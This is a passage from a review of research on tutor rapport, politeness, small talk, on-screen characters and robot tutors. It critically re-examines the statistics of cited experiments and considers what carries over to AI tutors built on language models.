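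Friends who timed their disclosures similarly rated their sessions higher for attentiveness and coordination, two components of rapport. Across all 12 pairs, however, those with more similar timing tended to get fewer of their attempted problems right. The researchers suggest that building a relationship and doing mathematics compete for limited time, which would fit the worry that small talk distracts from a lesson. Yet pairs who made similar numbers of disclosures got more problems right, so the conclusion depends on the kind of similarity measured. Similar use of praise was associated with higher ratings for attentiveness and coordination, but not significantly with success on problems. Most of the praise was general, such as "good job", and gave the tutee no information about what to do next.

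Sinha and colleagues call the share of problems solved "learning", but the tutee solved those problems beside a partner who had the answers. Vanacore and colleagues also argue for rapport by citing a finding that peer-tutoring pairs with higher rapport completed more problems. That finding is evidence of performance during practice, not of learning.

Sinha's 2016 paper does use the tests, and examines whether partners came to speak more alike, for example by talking at a similar rate. In about 87 per cent of sessions, a pair's rapport over the previous minute and a half improved predictions of how similar their speaking rates would be. Pairs whose speech became more alike also gained more on the tests. The correlation was 0.57, but with 12 pairs, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.86. Sinha proposes that rapport leads to similar speech, which leads to shared understanding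 and then to learning. However, predicting speech from rapport is weaker evidence of cause than changing rapport and measuring the effect. Solving a hard problem, for example, might make a pair both get on better and start talking faster.

### Hedged instructions

In a third analysis of the same 12 pairs, *I think you just got mixed up*, Madaio, Cassell and Ogan (2017) studied hedging, by which they mean softening a statement with words such as "just", "I guess" or "or something". A tutor who hedges might say "I would probably subtract the sixteen" instead of "subtract the sixteen". A developer could easily copy this wording. In politeness theory, hedging reduces the face threat of an instruction, but it could also show that the tutor isn't sure.

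The researchers found that tutors who were more confident in their own teaching hedged more, but only when rapport with their partner was low. In those pairs, the more confident tutors hedged about 3 per cent of their instructions, compared with 1 per cent among the less confident. This suggests that they hedged more out of tact than doubt. However, the rapport score reflects how likely rapport was to rise from one video clip to the next, not how high it was on average.

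Hedging also seemed to help strangers. When tutors hedged their instructions, tutees who didn't know them attempted and solved more problems. Hedged instructions did not predict gains on the tests, but hedged comments on the tutee's understanding did (coefficient 0.29, p = 0.05). Madaio and colleagues found no such benefits among closer pairs, and suggest that people who know each other well can be direct without causing offence.

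Their own figures make the advantage of hedging look less certain. Blunt comments on the tutee's understanding had a coefficient of 0.21 for test gains, with a standard error of 0.14, which is too close to the 0.29 for hedged comments to tell the two apart. Perhaps commenting on what a student has misunderstood helps however the tutor words it. The gap was wider for instructions, at 0.17 for hedged ones and −0.43 for blunt ones, but neither figure was reliably different from zero. The tutors also chose their own words, so a tutee's poor progress may have led to the blunt instructions rather than resulted from them.

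Tutors who were strangers to their partners gave positive feedback about twice as often as friends did (17 per cent of their tutoring remarks against 8 per cent), but their tutees did not solve significantly more problems. Much of that praise was probably meant to smooth things over. Friends commented more often on what their partner did or did not understand. If such comments help, closeness may be useful because it lets a tutor say "I don't think you understood this" without a long preamble. But the researchers had also expected friends to be more willing than strangers to tell a partner that an answer was wrong, and they were not.

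Because these papers all draw on the same 24 students, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be. They have been more useful for suggesting experiments than for settling how rapport affects learning.

### Student ratings and test scores

Developers often ask students whether a tutor helped them, since their answers are quick and easy to collect. Research on human teaching gives several reasons to distrust those answers. Roorda and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of "immediacy", the words and gestures a teacher uses to signal closeness. Immediacy was substantially associated with how much students thought they had learned, but less strongly with how much they had actually learned.

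The clearest experiment tested teaching methods rather than warmth. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, studied 149 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. They randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or to a class in which small groups tried the problems before the instructor explained them. The students then swapped methods for a second topic. Both methods covered the same material, and after each class the students took a test and rated how much they had learned.

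Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active class, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. The researchers think that students partly mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. Maya could make the same mistake. If one tutor asks her why the 3 also multiplies the 4, and another cheerfully shows her, she may well prefer the second and feel that it taught her more. A developer relying on students' ratings would then favour the worse tutor.

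*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found no significant correlation between students' ratings of their instructors and how much they learned over a whole course. It examined university courses split into sections, in which different instructors teach the same material and measure learning in the same way. Earlier meta-analyses had found a small to moderate correlation between a section's ratings and its results. Uttl and colleagues traced that correlation to small studies and publication bias, because journals are more likely to publish a small study when it happens to find a high correlation. The large studies showed little or no relationship.

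This result means that a high university course rating is poor evidence of learning, even when it averages the opinions of a whole class. It doesn't show that warm lecturers teach no better than cold ones, because students may also be rating the workload, the marking or the lecturer's punctuality.

Blazar and Kraft (2017), in *Teacher and Teaching Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors*, found a similar separation among younger students. They estimated the effects of individual upper-elementary teachers in the United States on students' test scores, happiness in class, behaviour and confidence in mathematics. Teachers had large effects on all of these, but those who were good at raising scores were often not equally good at improving attitudes and behaviour. The practices that predicted students' attitudes and behaviour included emotional support and classroom organisation.

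This is some of the most useful human evidence for judging AI tutors because it distinguishes making students happy in class from raising their scores. A teacher can do both, and many presumably do. Schools have good reason to want students to be happy in class whatever their scores, but they can't use either as a measure of the other.

### What carries over to software

Wording is the easiest thing to transfer to an AI tutor. A language model can hedge an instruction, turn it into a question or leave out the praise, and do so identically for thousands of students. Researchers can therefore test the findings on hedging far more rigorously than was possible with 12 pairs of teenagers. If the findings hold, Maya's tutor should be tactful in the first few sessions, when it is a stranger to her, and plainer later. Vanacore and colleagues caution, though, that some students may respond differently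 to the same text when it comes from an AI.

Teasing would be much harder to transfer. Friends can insult each other because they know from years of experience that the insults aren't meant. Sinha and colleagues counted references to things that partners had done together outside the study. Friends averaged about 4.5 and strangers almost none. Software that stores past sessions could remind Maya of an equation she got stuck on last week, much as the students sometimes recalled their earlier sessions, but it has no experiences in common with her outside the lessons.

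The theories behind the teacher research also assume that teachers offer more than a friendly manner. According to attachment theory, as Roorda and colleagues describe it, a sensitive teacher gives a child the security to explore, much as a parent does. In self-determination theory, students engage more when they feel competent, free to make choices and connected to other people, and teachers help by caring about them and taking an interest. On either account, it may matter that the teacher will remember Maya and care how she does. Maya might revise for Friday's test because her teacher will ask about it on Monday and will be disappointed if she hasn't tried. An AI tutor can ask the same question, but if Maya believes that nobody will be pleased or disappointed by her answer, the question may not motivate her to revise.

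Teachers also decide whom to call on, whom to move to a harder group and when to phone a parent, so a good relationship can bring a student opportunities as well as encouragement. An AI tutor usually makes none of these decisions. It may have an advantage for students who are often in conflict with their teacher, because they could start each session without that history. Whether they would learn more as a result is unknown, since their behaviour may cause both the conflict and the low scores.

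To separate the effect of a tutor's manner from that of a real person's interest, a school could give two groups of students the same warm AI tutor. In one group, a teacher would also read the session logs each week and ask each student about them. If that group did better on an unaided test after the same amount of practice, it would show that students gain something from being known by a teacher that friendly software alone doesn't provide.

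## Experiments with on-screen tutors: characters, politeness and small talk

Researchers can change how a software tutor looks or speaks while keeping the lesson the same, and randomly assign students to each version, which is rarely possible with human teachers. They have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with scripted animated characters. Few of these characters could converse freely, so the results are better evidence about single features, such as a face, a polite phrase or a remark about football, than about a tutor that writes its own replies.

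### A face on the screen

The belief that a likeable character helps students learn owes much to a 1997 experiment by Lester and colleagues, in which 100 middle-school students used learning software with an animated adviser called Herman the Bug. The researchers reported that a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, could greatly improve how students perceived the learning experience, and they called this the persona effect. The finding was about students' perceptions, but the term soon took on a broader meaning. Wang and Johnson describe the persona effect in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* as the idea that a lifelike character could make learning itself easier.

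Attempts to show that on-screen characters improve learning had mixed results. In their account of the early research, Wang and colleagues mention one animated character that made the material seem less difficult and another that students liked because it responded to them socially, but neither produced significant learning gains. In two further studies, by Moreno and Mayer and by Graesser and colleagues, the character's voice contributed to learning but its animated figure did not.

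A voice may help for reasons unrelated to rapport. If Maya hears an explanation of 3(x + 4) = 18, she can keep her eyes on the equation, but if she reads it, she has to look back and forth. Comparing two voices rules out this explanation, because she can watch the equation with either one. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (Castro-Alonso et al., 2021) describes several such comparisons. In a 2003 experiment, 40 psychology undergraduates learned how lightning forms, and those who heard a human voice did better on retention and transfer than those who heard a machine voice. Two experiments with mathematics lessons, published in 2005, had similar results. But in 2020, 98 adults learned about lightning equally well from a human voice and a high-quality synthetic one. Perhaps the older machine voices did worse because they were unpleasant or tiring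 to listen to.

In the 2020 experiment, participants trusted the human voice most but didn't reliably learn more from it, according to Nouwen and colleagues. Their review includes another experiment in which students felt they had learned more from an expressive voice than from a dull one, though they scored only slightly higher on the test.

Adding social features does not always make a tutor seem more sociable. *All or nothing* (Dirkin, Mishra and Altermatt, 2005) compared a text-only lesson with versions that used a voice, a voice with a still picture of a character, or a fully animated social character. Students reported more social presence, the sense of being with somebody, in the text-only and fully animated versions than in the two intermediate ones. They also viewed the learning experience more positively with text alone. A still face with a voice may draw attention to what is missing,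 while readers of a text can imagine a speaker. Many LLM tutors are plain text chats, and these experiments give developers little reason to add a face.

### Polite and blunt corrections

Wang and colleagues argued that if students respond to software socially, its politeness should matter more than its appearance, which researchers had been varying instead. Both groups in their experiment therefore had the same animated character and synthetic voice, and only the wording of the hints and feedback differed. Students spent an average of 36 minutes learning to use the factory-simulation software. A hidden human tutor watched what each student did and chose what kind of help to give, and the computer phrased it politely or bluntly.

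Afterwards, the students took a test of solving problems with the software. The 20 students with the polite tutor averaged 19.45 and the 17 with the direct tutor averaged 15.65 (p = 0.040). The standard deviations were 5.61 and 5.15, which combine to about 5.40, so

d = (19.45 − 15.65) / 5.40 ≈ 0.70.

This is a surprisingly large effect. Wisniewski and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.48 for feedback of all kinds, and it would be odd if the politeness of feedback mattered more than the feedback itself. But with only 37 students, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from about 0.04 to 1.37.

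The exclusions weaken the result further. Of the 51 students who took part, 14 are missing from the analysis. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether these include the five who took part in a pilot. They say they left out "a few problematic and extreme cases" because of technical difficulties, very extreme personality profiles, or a student's ability to complete the task without help. They don't say how many students they dropped for each reason or from each group.

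Dropping the able students is the most worrying of these decisions. They would probably have scored well, and the researchers may have identified them by watching how they got on with their assigned tutor. If more of them came from the direct group, leaving them out lowered that group's average. Including just one more student in the direct group, with a score of 22, would have raised the p-value to about 0.06.

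The students also didn't take a knowledge test before the lesson, so the "learning gains" in the paper are differences between the groups' final scores. In groups this small, one could easily have started with more students who already understood the subject. The confidence interval accounts for that possibility, but a pre-test would have made the interval considerably narrower.

Wang and colleagues then divided the students in eight ways: by computer skills, engineering background, preference for indirect help, amount of feedback, extroversion, enjoyment of hard thinking, liking for the tutor, and wish to work with it again. This produced 17 subgroups. If politeness had no effect, 17 independent tests would still have a 58 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The subgroups overlap, so this figure is only a guide, but a few striking results among so many subgroups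 are unsurprising.

Among the 28 students from outside engineering, those with the polite tutor averaged 18.8 and those with the direct tutor 14.1 (p = 0.024). The published averages imply that the nine engineering students scored about 21 with either tutor. Wang and colleagues suggest that politeness matters more to students who find the task hard and so rely more on the tutor. They may be right, but the effects in the two groups differ by about four points, with a standard error of nearly four. The results therefore don't show that politeness affected the groups differently, even though the difference between tutors was significant in only one of them.

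The subgroups also provide some evidence on whether liking a tutor matters. Students said afterwards whether they had liked their tutor, and the published averages and test statistics are enough to reconstruct the full comparison. The number of students is in brackets.

| | Liked the tutor | Did not, or had no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tutor | 20.3 (12) | 18.1 (8) |
| Direct tutor | 15.5 (8) | 15.8 (9) |

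Wang and colleagues remark that making students like the tutor appeared to help them learn. The table offers little support for this. Students who liked the direct tutor scored no better than students who didn't, and the polite tutor's students scored higher in both columns. The groups are tiny, but the pattern suggests that if polite wording helped, it did so in some way other than making students like the tutor. For example, a hint phrased as a question may make a student stop and think about the answer.

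Wang and Johnson repeated the comparison with Tactical Iraqi, a program that teaches service members spoken Iraqi Arabic. Sixty-one volunteers, with an average age of 38, trained for an hour on each of two days. The software checked their answers and gave feedback as text from a still character. After a mistake, the direct feedback might read, "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.' Try again." The polite feedback gave the same correction, added that the question was usually hard, and ended, "How about we try it again?"

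The polite group averaged 7.08 on the quizzes and the direct group 6.56, an effect size of only 0.14 (p = 0.626). The polite group did better on questions with spoken answers (5.08 against 3.64, p = 0.037) and somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions (1.92 against 2.68, p = 0.180). Wang and Johnson emphasise the spoken questions because they are harder and closer to the purpose of the course. That would be a good reason to make them the main outcome before the experiment, but it is less persuasive after the results are known.

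The scores are also hard to interpret. Learners took quizzes on the lessons they had covered and earned one point per correct answer, so someone who moved faster could score higher without knowing any lesson better. The analysis covers only 50 of the 61 volunteers, and the paper explains the loss of only seven of the other 11.

The polite group did gain more confidence in its ability to learn Arabic, with a rise of 0.85 points compared with 0.37 for the direct group (p = 0.045). The learners' sense of autonomy did not differ between the groups, which fits poorly with politeness theory, because softening an order is supposed to protect the wish to act freely. In the factory experiment, the polite tutor appeared to help most among students who preferred indirect help. Wang and Johnson found no such pattern, but their questionnaire for this preference had an alpha of only 0.29, too low for a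 fair test.

### Politeness in the classroom

In *Polite web-based intelligent tutors*, McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011) compared polite and direct versions of a tutor with 132 high-school students in a classroom. The polite version gave hints such as "Let's convert the units of the first item", and the direct version gave hints such as "Convert the units of the first item now". Students took one test immediately and another after a delay, both with conceptual questions and near-transfer questions, which are close to the problems students have practised. Politeness brought no benefit on either test.

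If the two groups were about equal in size, a study this large had roughly a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.70, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.2. The result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in the factory experiment, but a small effect remains possible.

Prior knowledge might explain why politeness seems to work in some experiments and not in others. Students who know little make more mistakes, need more help and have more to be embarrassed about, and an earlier laboratory study found that politeness mainly helped them. McLaren and colleagues used a questionnaire to divide their students by prior knowledge and found no extra benefit for those who knew less. They did find a benefit among the students who made the most errors while using the tutor, and they suggest that politeness may help needier students even in a classroom.

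Grouping students by their errors during the lesson is risky, because the tutor's wording could affect how many errors they make. Suppose blunt corrections make careless students concentrate. The high-error group with the direct tutor would then be mostly students with real difficulties, while the high-error group with the polite tutor would also include some careless students. The polite tutor's group would do better on the test even if politeness did not help anyone learn.

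The factory experiment had a similar result. Among the 26 students who received at least 20 messages from the tutor, the polite group scored 18.2 and the direct group 13.8 (p = 0.026), while politeness seemed to matter less for the 11 who received fewer. Both findings fit the prediction that politeness helps most when the tutor has many corrections to soften. But students who needed more help received more messages, so this comparison also grouped students by what happened during the lesson. An experimenter could avoid the problem by randomly assigning students either problems that nearly everyone gets wrong at first or easier ones, and varying the tutor's politeness within each set.

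### Small talk

Unlike politely worded corrections, small talk adds material unrelated to the lesson. In *What happens when pedagogical agents are off-task?*, a blog post about his research, Veletsianos (2012) explains why it might still be useful. Talk about football or local news may help an instructor and a learner get on, and make the lesson more relaxed. Few researchers had examined whether this works for an on-screen character.

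*How do learners respond to pedagogical agents that deliver social-oriented non-task messages* (2012) reports an experiment in which Veletsianos added off-task comments to a tutorial. Learning and students' opinion of the character's ability to interact both rose slightly, but not significantly, with some comments and fell significantly with more. Students found the purely on-task character efficient but impersonal. They remembered the off-task conversations but found them distracting.

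This quasi-experiment lacked full random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the pattern resembles the curve that Kennedy and colleagues proposed for robots, in which social behaviour helps learning up to a point and then hinders it. It also fits the research on seductive details.

The drop in students' opinion of the character matters as much as the drop in learning. If a tutor chats so much that Maya thinks less of it, she is unlikely to spend the extra time studying with it that could make up for learning less per minute.

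An LLM tutor might do better than a scripted character because it can respond to what Maya says. If she has no interest in football, it can drop the subject. But it can also keep chatting for as long as she does, and ten minutes of good conversation leave less time for algebra than two scripted remarks would.

Personal talk related to the task may be more promising. Nouwen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a pedagogical agent made brief, relevant disclosures about itself. Students felt closer to it, trusted it more and accepted its feedback more readily, especially when the feedback was negative. Accepting a correction helps students learn from it but doesn't guarantee that they will. A language model that told Maya it used to struggle with brackets would be making the story up, but it could truthfully say that many students find them hard.

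### With a character or without one

Most experiments on screen characters are too small to be conclusive on their own. Castro-Alonso and colleagues pooled 32 comparisons from 21 articles published between 2012 and 2019, with 2,104 participants in total, or about 66 per comparison. The average effect on learning was g = 0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.34). An earlier meta-analysis by Schroeder and colleagues (2013), covering 43 studies and 3,088 people, also found a small benefit.

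Neither average measures the effect of warmth. Castro-Alonso and colleagues pooled experiments that compared learning with a character to learning without one, and most pooled results in this field use that comparison rather than comparing a warm character with a neutral one. A character may help by pointing to the relevant part of a diagram, which an unfriendly character could do just as well.

The meta-analysis does offer some indirect evidence. If warmth caused the benefit, characters that smile, gesture and look at the learner should have larger effects than characters that don't. Castro-Alonso and colleagues found no such pattern:

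- Characters that gestured had an effect of 0.26, which was not reliably different from the effect of those that didn't.
- Characters that directed their gaze had an effect of 0.19, against 0.23 for those that didn't.
- Characters with motionless faces had the largest effect of any facial type, at 0.42, though the differences between types were within the range of chance.
- Flat, two-dimensional characters had an effect of 0.38 and three-dimensional ones 0.11, a difference that just reached significance (p = 0.049).

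These figures come from comparing different studies, so differences in the lessons or students could hide a real effect of expressiveness. Castro-Alonso and colleagues interpret the lack of differences as support for Reeves and Nass's view of computers as social actors. On this view, people respond socially to any character, so extra expressiveness adds nothing. But the figures would be the same if nobody responded socially and the characters helped for other reasons.

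Some of the 0.20 may also reflect weak study designs. Studies that randomly assigned individual students had an average effect of 0.15, compared with 0.56 for studies that assigned whole classes or groups. With only a few classes, one good teacher or one unusually able class can produce a large difference. Effects also varied by country, from 0.02 in American studies to 0.38 elsewhere, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap.

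The analysis left out characters that communicated only through on-screen text, so it covers little that resembles a chat with a language model. Research on tutors that use language models has grown quickly. Li and Zheng (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents*, found 52 studies from November 2022 to January 2025, covering schools, universities and informal learning. Their review maps what researchers have studied but does not pool the effects.

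One argument against characters is that they use up attention. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 37 comparisons from 24 papers in which learners rated their own mental effort with or without a character. On average, learners reported very slightly less effort with a character (an effect of −0.053). The published confidence interval, from −0.120 to −0.014, is not centred on that estimate, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, and it is unclear whether the reduction differs from zero.

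Characters don't seem to make lessons feel much harder on average, but they can still distract students. Li and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which a character clearly drew students' visual attention away during a simple task. An occasional glance at a character may do little harm when the material is easy, but a rating of overall effort would not reveal a brief lapse of attention at a crucial step.

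Reviews repeatedly find that students like having a character. *A Systematic Review of Pedagogical Agents' Persona, Motivation, and Cognitive Load Implications* (2014) examined 99 outcome measures and concluded that learners may prefer a lesson with a character, but that the character improves motivation only for some groups under some conditions. Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of schoolchildren in *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education*. The children preferred certain kinds of character but did not always learn better with them. Teaching strategies that work for human teachers also worked when a character used them.

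*Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), the most recent large meta-analysis of schoolchildren, found both benefits named in its title. *Designing and Learning With Pedagogical Agents*, an overview of 17 earlier reviews, found small benefits for learning and motivation but concluded that researchers still cannot say how to design a character for a particular setting.

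### Cheerful and neutral characters

Research on characters that show emotion comes closest to testing warmth. *Can Affective Agents Improve the Effectiveness of Multimedia Learning?* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of characters that smile, speak enthusiastically or encourage students after a mistake. Most of the studies compared these characters with a neutral one, but some compared them with no character. The review combines both kinds of study and reports the median effect for each outcome.

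| Outcome | Studies that found a gain | Median d |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 10 of 16 | 0.45 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 16 of 17 | 0.52 |
| Learning, all tests | 14 of 32 | |
| Retention | | 0.18 |
| Comprehension | | 0.32 |
| Transfer | | 0.14 |

Of the 18 studies that found no gain in learning, 17 found no significant difference and one found that the character harmed comprehension. Cheerful characters nearly always raised motivation but raised test scores less than half the time. Roorda and colleagues found a similar gap between engagement and achievement for human teachers, but their findings were correlations. These experiments are better evidence because the researchers chose which character each student saw.

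A median gives a study of 30 people the same weight as a study of 300, so these are rough estimates. They also show why so many experiments find no effect. An experiment needs about 800 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 on transfer, but only about 60 in each group for an effect of 0.52 on motivation. Some studies that found a gain in motivation but none in learning probably had just enough students to detect the first and far too few to detect the second.

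In an experiment by Horovitz and Mayer (2021), university students watched a lesson on binomial probability from either a happy or a bored instructor. Students with the happy instructor were more motivated but learned no more, even though using a bored instructor for comparison, rather than a neutral one, favoured the happy instructor.

Nouwen and colleagues cite Guo and Goh's 2015 meta-analysis of emotional characters as evidence that connections with such tutors can improve engagement and learning. In an experiment Guo and Goh published in 2016, students played a game about finding and using information with a ghost-shaped character. One version of the character smiled after a wrong answer and told the student not to be discouraged, while the other stayed neutral. Wang, Gong and colleagues report that the encouraging version did not improve learning.

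Other experiments suggest that the way a character shows emotion can affect learning and motivation. Liew and colleagues found that a character with both a smile and an enthusiastic voice improved learning in a programming lesson. In an earlier experiment, a smile alone tended to reduce motivation, and the reviewers suggest that students may have thought it fake. Beege and colleagues found that emotional characters helped learners with a large working-memory capacity and hindered those with a small one. This supports the concern that social cues most hinder students who are already struggling to keep track of the material.

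### Relationships as enabling conditions

Nouwen and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between motivation and test scores, describing relationships with a tutor as "enabling conditions". On this view, feeling supported makes students more willing to try, to persist and to admit what they don't understand, but these changes raise scores only when the teaching is good enough. Maya might happily tell a friendly tutor that brackets confuse her, but this won't help her if the tutor then explains them poorly.

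Most of the studies in their review lasted a single session, so they are badly suited to testing this idea. If motivation works mainly by bringing students back for more practice, a single session leaves no time for that to happen. Only one study collected any data as late as two weeks afterwards, from questions about students' confidence.

One experiment in the review did measure some of the steps between rapport and learning. Wang and colleagues (2025, a different Wang) tested an agent that immediately sympathised when a student showed frustration. Students felt more supported and spent longer on the tasks, and their quiz scores rose. They did best on transfer when the agent also tried to improve their mood. Some of the gain may have come from the extra practice, which would fit the enabling account but would not show that students learned more per minute.

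An experiment by Krämer and colleagues (2016) is the closest to a direct test of rapport. One version of their character smiled and nodded at appropriate moments, and the other did not. According to a review by Nouwen and colleagues, students with the responsive character made more effort and performed better, but did not report more motivation or rapport. If so, students can benefit from behaviour associated with rapport without noticing any rapport. But elsewhere in the review, Nouwen and colleagues write that students did report more rapport and that the effects were mainly motivational. Because these accounts conflict, the study is weak support for either.

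The review also describes a science lesson on genetically modified food in which researchers measured students' trust in the character separately from their trust in its message. Only trust in the message predicted learning. This is a correlation, and students may have trusted the message more because they understood it. Even so, researchers who asked only whether students trusted or liked their tutor would have missed the kind of trust that went with learning.

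## Experiments with robot tutors

A robot can turn its head towards a child, lean forward, wave and change its voice, so researchers can vary its social behaviour far more than that of a character on a screen. They can also program every gesture and repeat it exactly. Many of the robots in these experiments were Naos, small humanoids that can gesture but whose faces have no moving parts. Most of the pupils were children who had a single one-to-one lesson. Groups often had as few as a dozen pupils, and some striking headline results depend on comparing groups that small.

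### A social robot and an asocial one

Later researchers often cite *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) as evidence that a friendly robot can harm learning. The study tested 45 children aged 7 or 8 who had not learned about prime numbers. Eleven only practised division. The other 34 had a lesson on testing whether a number is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Eleven had the lesson from a touchscreen with a recorded voice, 11 from an "asocial" Nao robot, and 12 from a "social" one.

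The researchers modelled the social robot on a human tutor they had watched. It used the child's name, looked back when the child looked at it, waved as it said hello, and chose from eight feedback phrases. The asocial robot never used the child's name and looked up and away. It had only two feedback phrases, and it waved halfway through a sentence.

Before and after the lesson, the children sorted 12 numbers into "prime" and "not prime". Children with the asocial robot improved from 6.27 to 8.45 (p = 0.027), and those with the social robot from 5.83 to 7.17 (p = 0.132). Kennedy and colleagues concluded that the asocial robot led to greater learning gains.

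These two p-values don't support that conclusion. Each one compares a group with its own earlier score, and the paper doesn't test one group's gain against the other's. Its figures make that test possible. In the tests it does report, t is the average gain divided by its standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance. The asocial robot's pupils gained 2.18 points with t = 2.597, so the standard error is 0.84. The social robot's pupils gained 1.34 points with t = 1.627, so the standard error is 0.82. Then

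difference = 2.18 − 1.34 = 0.84

standard error of the difference = √(0.84² + 0.82²) ≈ 1.2

The difference in gains is smaller than its standard error (t ≈ 0.7, p ≈ 0.5). Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 points in favour of the social robot to 3.3 in favour of the asocial one. The final scores alone differ by 1.28 points, which could also easily be due to chance. If the true effect were as large as the difference in gains, about 0.3 standard deviations, a study would need around 175 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

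Part of the trouble is that children can guess many of the test answers. A child who knows nothing about primes can expect to get 6 of the 12 right. If she guesses both times, luck alone gives the change in her score a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 points. The actual standard deviation of the gains was about 2.8, so guessing could account for most of the variation in gains between children.

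The robots also differed in how they taught. Every child sorted 24 numbers in the second round of division practice. The asocial robot split these equally among the four divisors, while the social robot gave more practice on the divisors that a child had got wrong, which should have helped its pupils. But the asocial robot reminded every child of all four division rules, while the social robot gave a reminder only after a mistake, an average of 1.83 reminders per child.

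Kennedy and colleagues doubt that the missing reminders mattered, because children who received fewer reminders from the social robot tended to improve more (r = −0.418). But they received fewer because they made fewer mistakes, so the correlation can't show what would have happened if the robot had reminded everyone.

There is stronger evidence that the children responded differently to the two robots. While the robot explained primes using two examples on the screen, the children looked at the social robot for 26.9 seconds of each minute and at the asocial one for 17.0 (p = 0.016). The distraction argument predicts this difference, but the paper doesn't report whether the children who looked at the robot most learned least.

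Only 17 per cent of the children taught by the social robot said it was like a teacher, compared with 64 per cent of those taught by the asocial robot, even though the experimenters had told all the children several times that the robot was a teacher. Whether a child saw the robot as a teacher was almost unrelated to how well the child did (r = −0.11).

### The same lesson with the opposite headline

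The same group soon published a second experiment with the prime-number lesson, and its title suggests the opposite result. *Higher Nonverbal Immediacy Leads to Greater Learning Gains in Child-Robot Tutoring Interactions* (Kennedy, Baxter and colleagues, 2015) compared an expressive robot, which leaned forward, gestured often and looked at the child, with a flat one, which leaned back, kept still, looked away and spoke in a dull voice. The 11 children with the expressive robot improved from 5.09 to 7.00 (p = 0.012). The 12 with the flat robot improved from 7.08 to 8.00, which was not significant.

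The paper reports no significant difference between the two groups. The same calculation as before shows that the gains differ by 0.99 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. This makes t about 0.7 again, so the evidence is as weak as the other experiment's evidence for the opposite conclusion.

The starting scores make the second headline even harder to accept. None of these children knew about primes either, so both groups should have started near 6. The two-point gap between them was probably chance, and a group that starts low by chance will tend to score higher on the next test even without teaching. The flat robot's pupils finished a point ahead, though that difference could also be chance.

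The children did see the robots differently. Six of the 11 with the expressive robot said it was like a friend, compared with one of the 12 with the flat robot (p = 0.027). Both groups looked at their robot for about the same time during the lesson on primes, so a friendlier manner does not always lead to the extra looking seen in the first experiment.

*The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning* (2017) tried to reconcile the two results. The researchers showed 157 adults a 42-second clip of one of the four robots, or of a human tutor giving the same lesson, and asked them to rate the tutor's nonverbal immediacy, meaning gestures, gaze and other signals of closeness.

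| Robot | Children | Before | After | Gain | Adults' rating of immediacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 12 | 5.83 | 7.17 | 1.34 | 49.0 |
| Asocial | 11 | 6.27 | 8.45 | 2.18 | 48.5 |
| Expressive | 11 | 5.09 | 7.00 | 1.91 | 48.4 |
| Flat | 12 | 7.08 | 8.00 | 0.92 | Significantly lower than the others |

Across the five tutors, higher ratings went with more learning (r = 0.70), but a correlation based on five points is very uncertain (p = 0.188). The ratings are more useful for interpreting the first experiment, because adults judged the asocial robot to be almost exactly as expressive as the social one. The asocial robot made the same gestures at the wrong moments, so the experiment largely compared well-timed with badly timed behaviour and provides little evidence on whether a tutor should be warm or reserved.

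Children learned most from the human tutor. The paper suggests that a robot that gestures and gazes like a person but never moves its face may raise expectations it can't meet. The human could also adjust to each child, which may have mattered more than facial expressions.

### Friendly talk and a test the following week

The group's experiment on what a robot says is more relevant to LLM tutors, which usually have no body. In *Social Robot Tutoring for Child Second Language Learning*, Kennedy, Baxter and colleagues (2016) used a robot to teach children aged 8 and 9 when French nouns take "le" and when "la". The robot gave 40 children the same lesson with the same lively gestures. With 20 of them, it also used their names, told them about itself, asked about their hobbies, said "we" and "our", and praised them more warmly. With the other 20, it did none of this. A further 27 children took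 the tests but had no lesson.

This test was better than the one on primes. Each of its 12 questions had four possible answers, so guessing would earn only about 3 points. Most questions used words that had not appeared in the lesson, so children had to apply the rules to new cases. They took the test on paper, where they couldn't see the robot, and took it again the following week without warning.

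| Group | Before | Straight after | Following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly talk | 3.65 | 7.00 | 6.58 |
| Plain talk | 3.65 | 7.45 | 6.84 |
| No lesson | 3.96 | | 3.89 |

The children learned a good deal from both robots and remembered most of it. The friendly robot's pupils gained 3.35 points by the end of the lesson, and the plain robot's gained 3.80 (p = 0.641). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.4 points in favour of plain talk to 1.5 in favour of friendly talk. There was no sign that friendly talk improved learning, though a benefit of up to about half a standard deviation remains possible.

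The children clearly noticed the difference, giving the friendly robot 44.9 and the plain one 31.2 on a questionnaire about such behaviours. But Kennedy and colleagues point out that noticing friendly behaviour is different from feeling closer to the robot, which they did not measure. *The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning* describes an experiment by Kanda and colleagues in which children preferred a robot that made social remarks but learned no more from it than from one that didn't.

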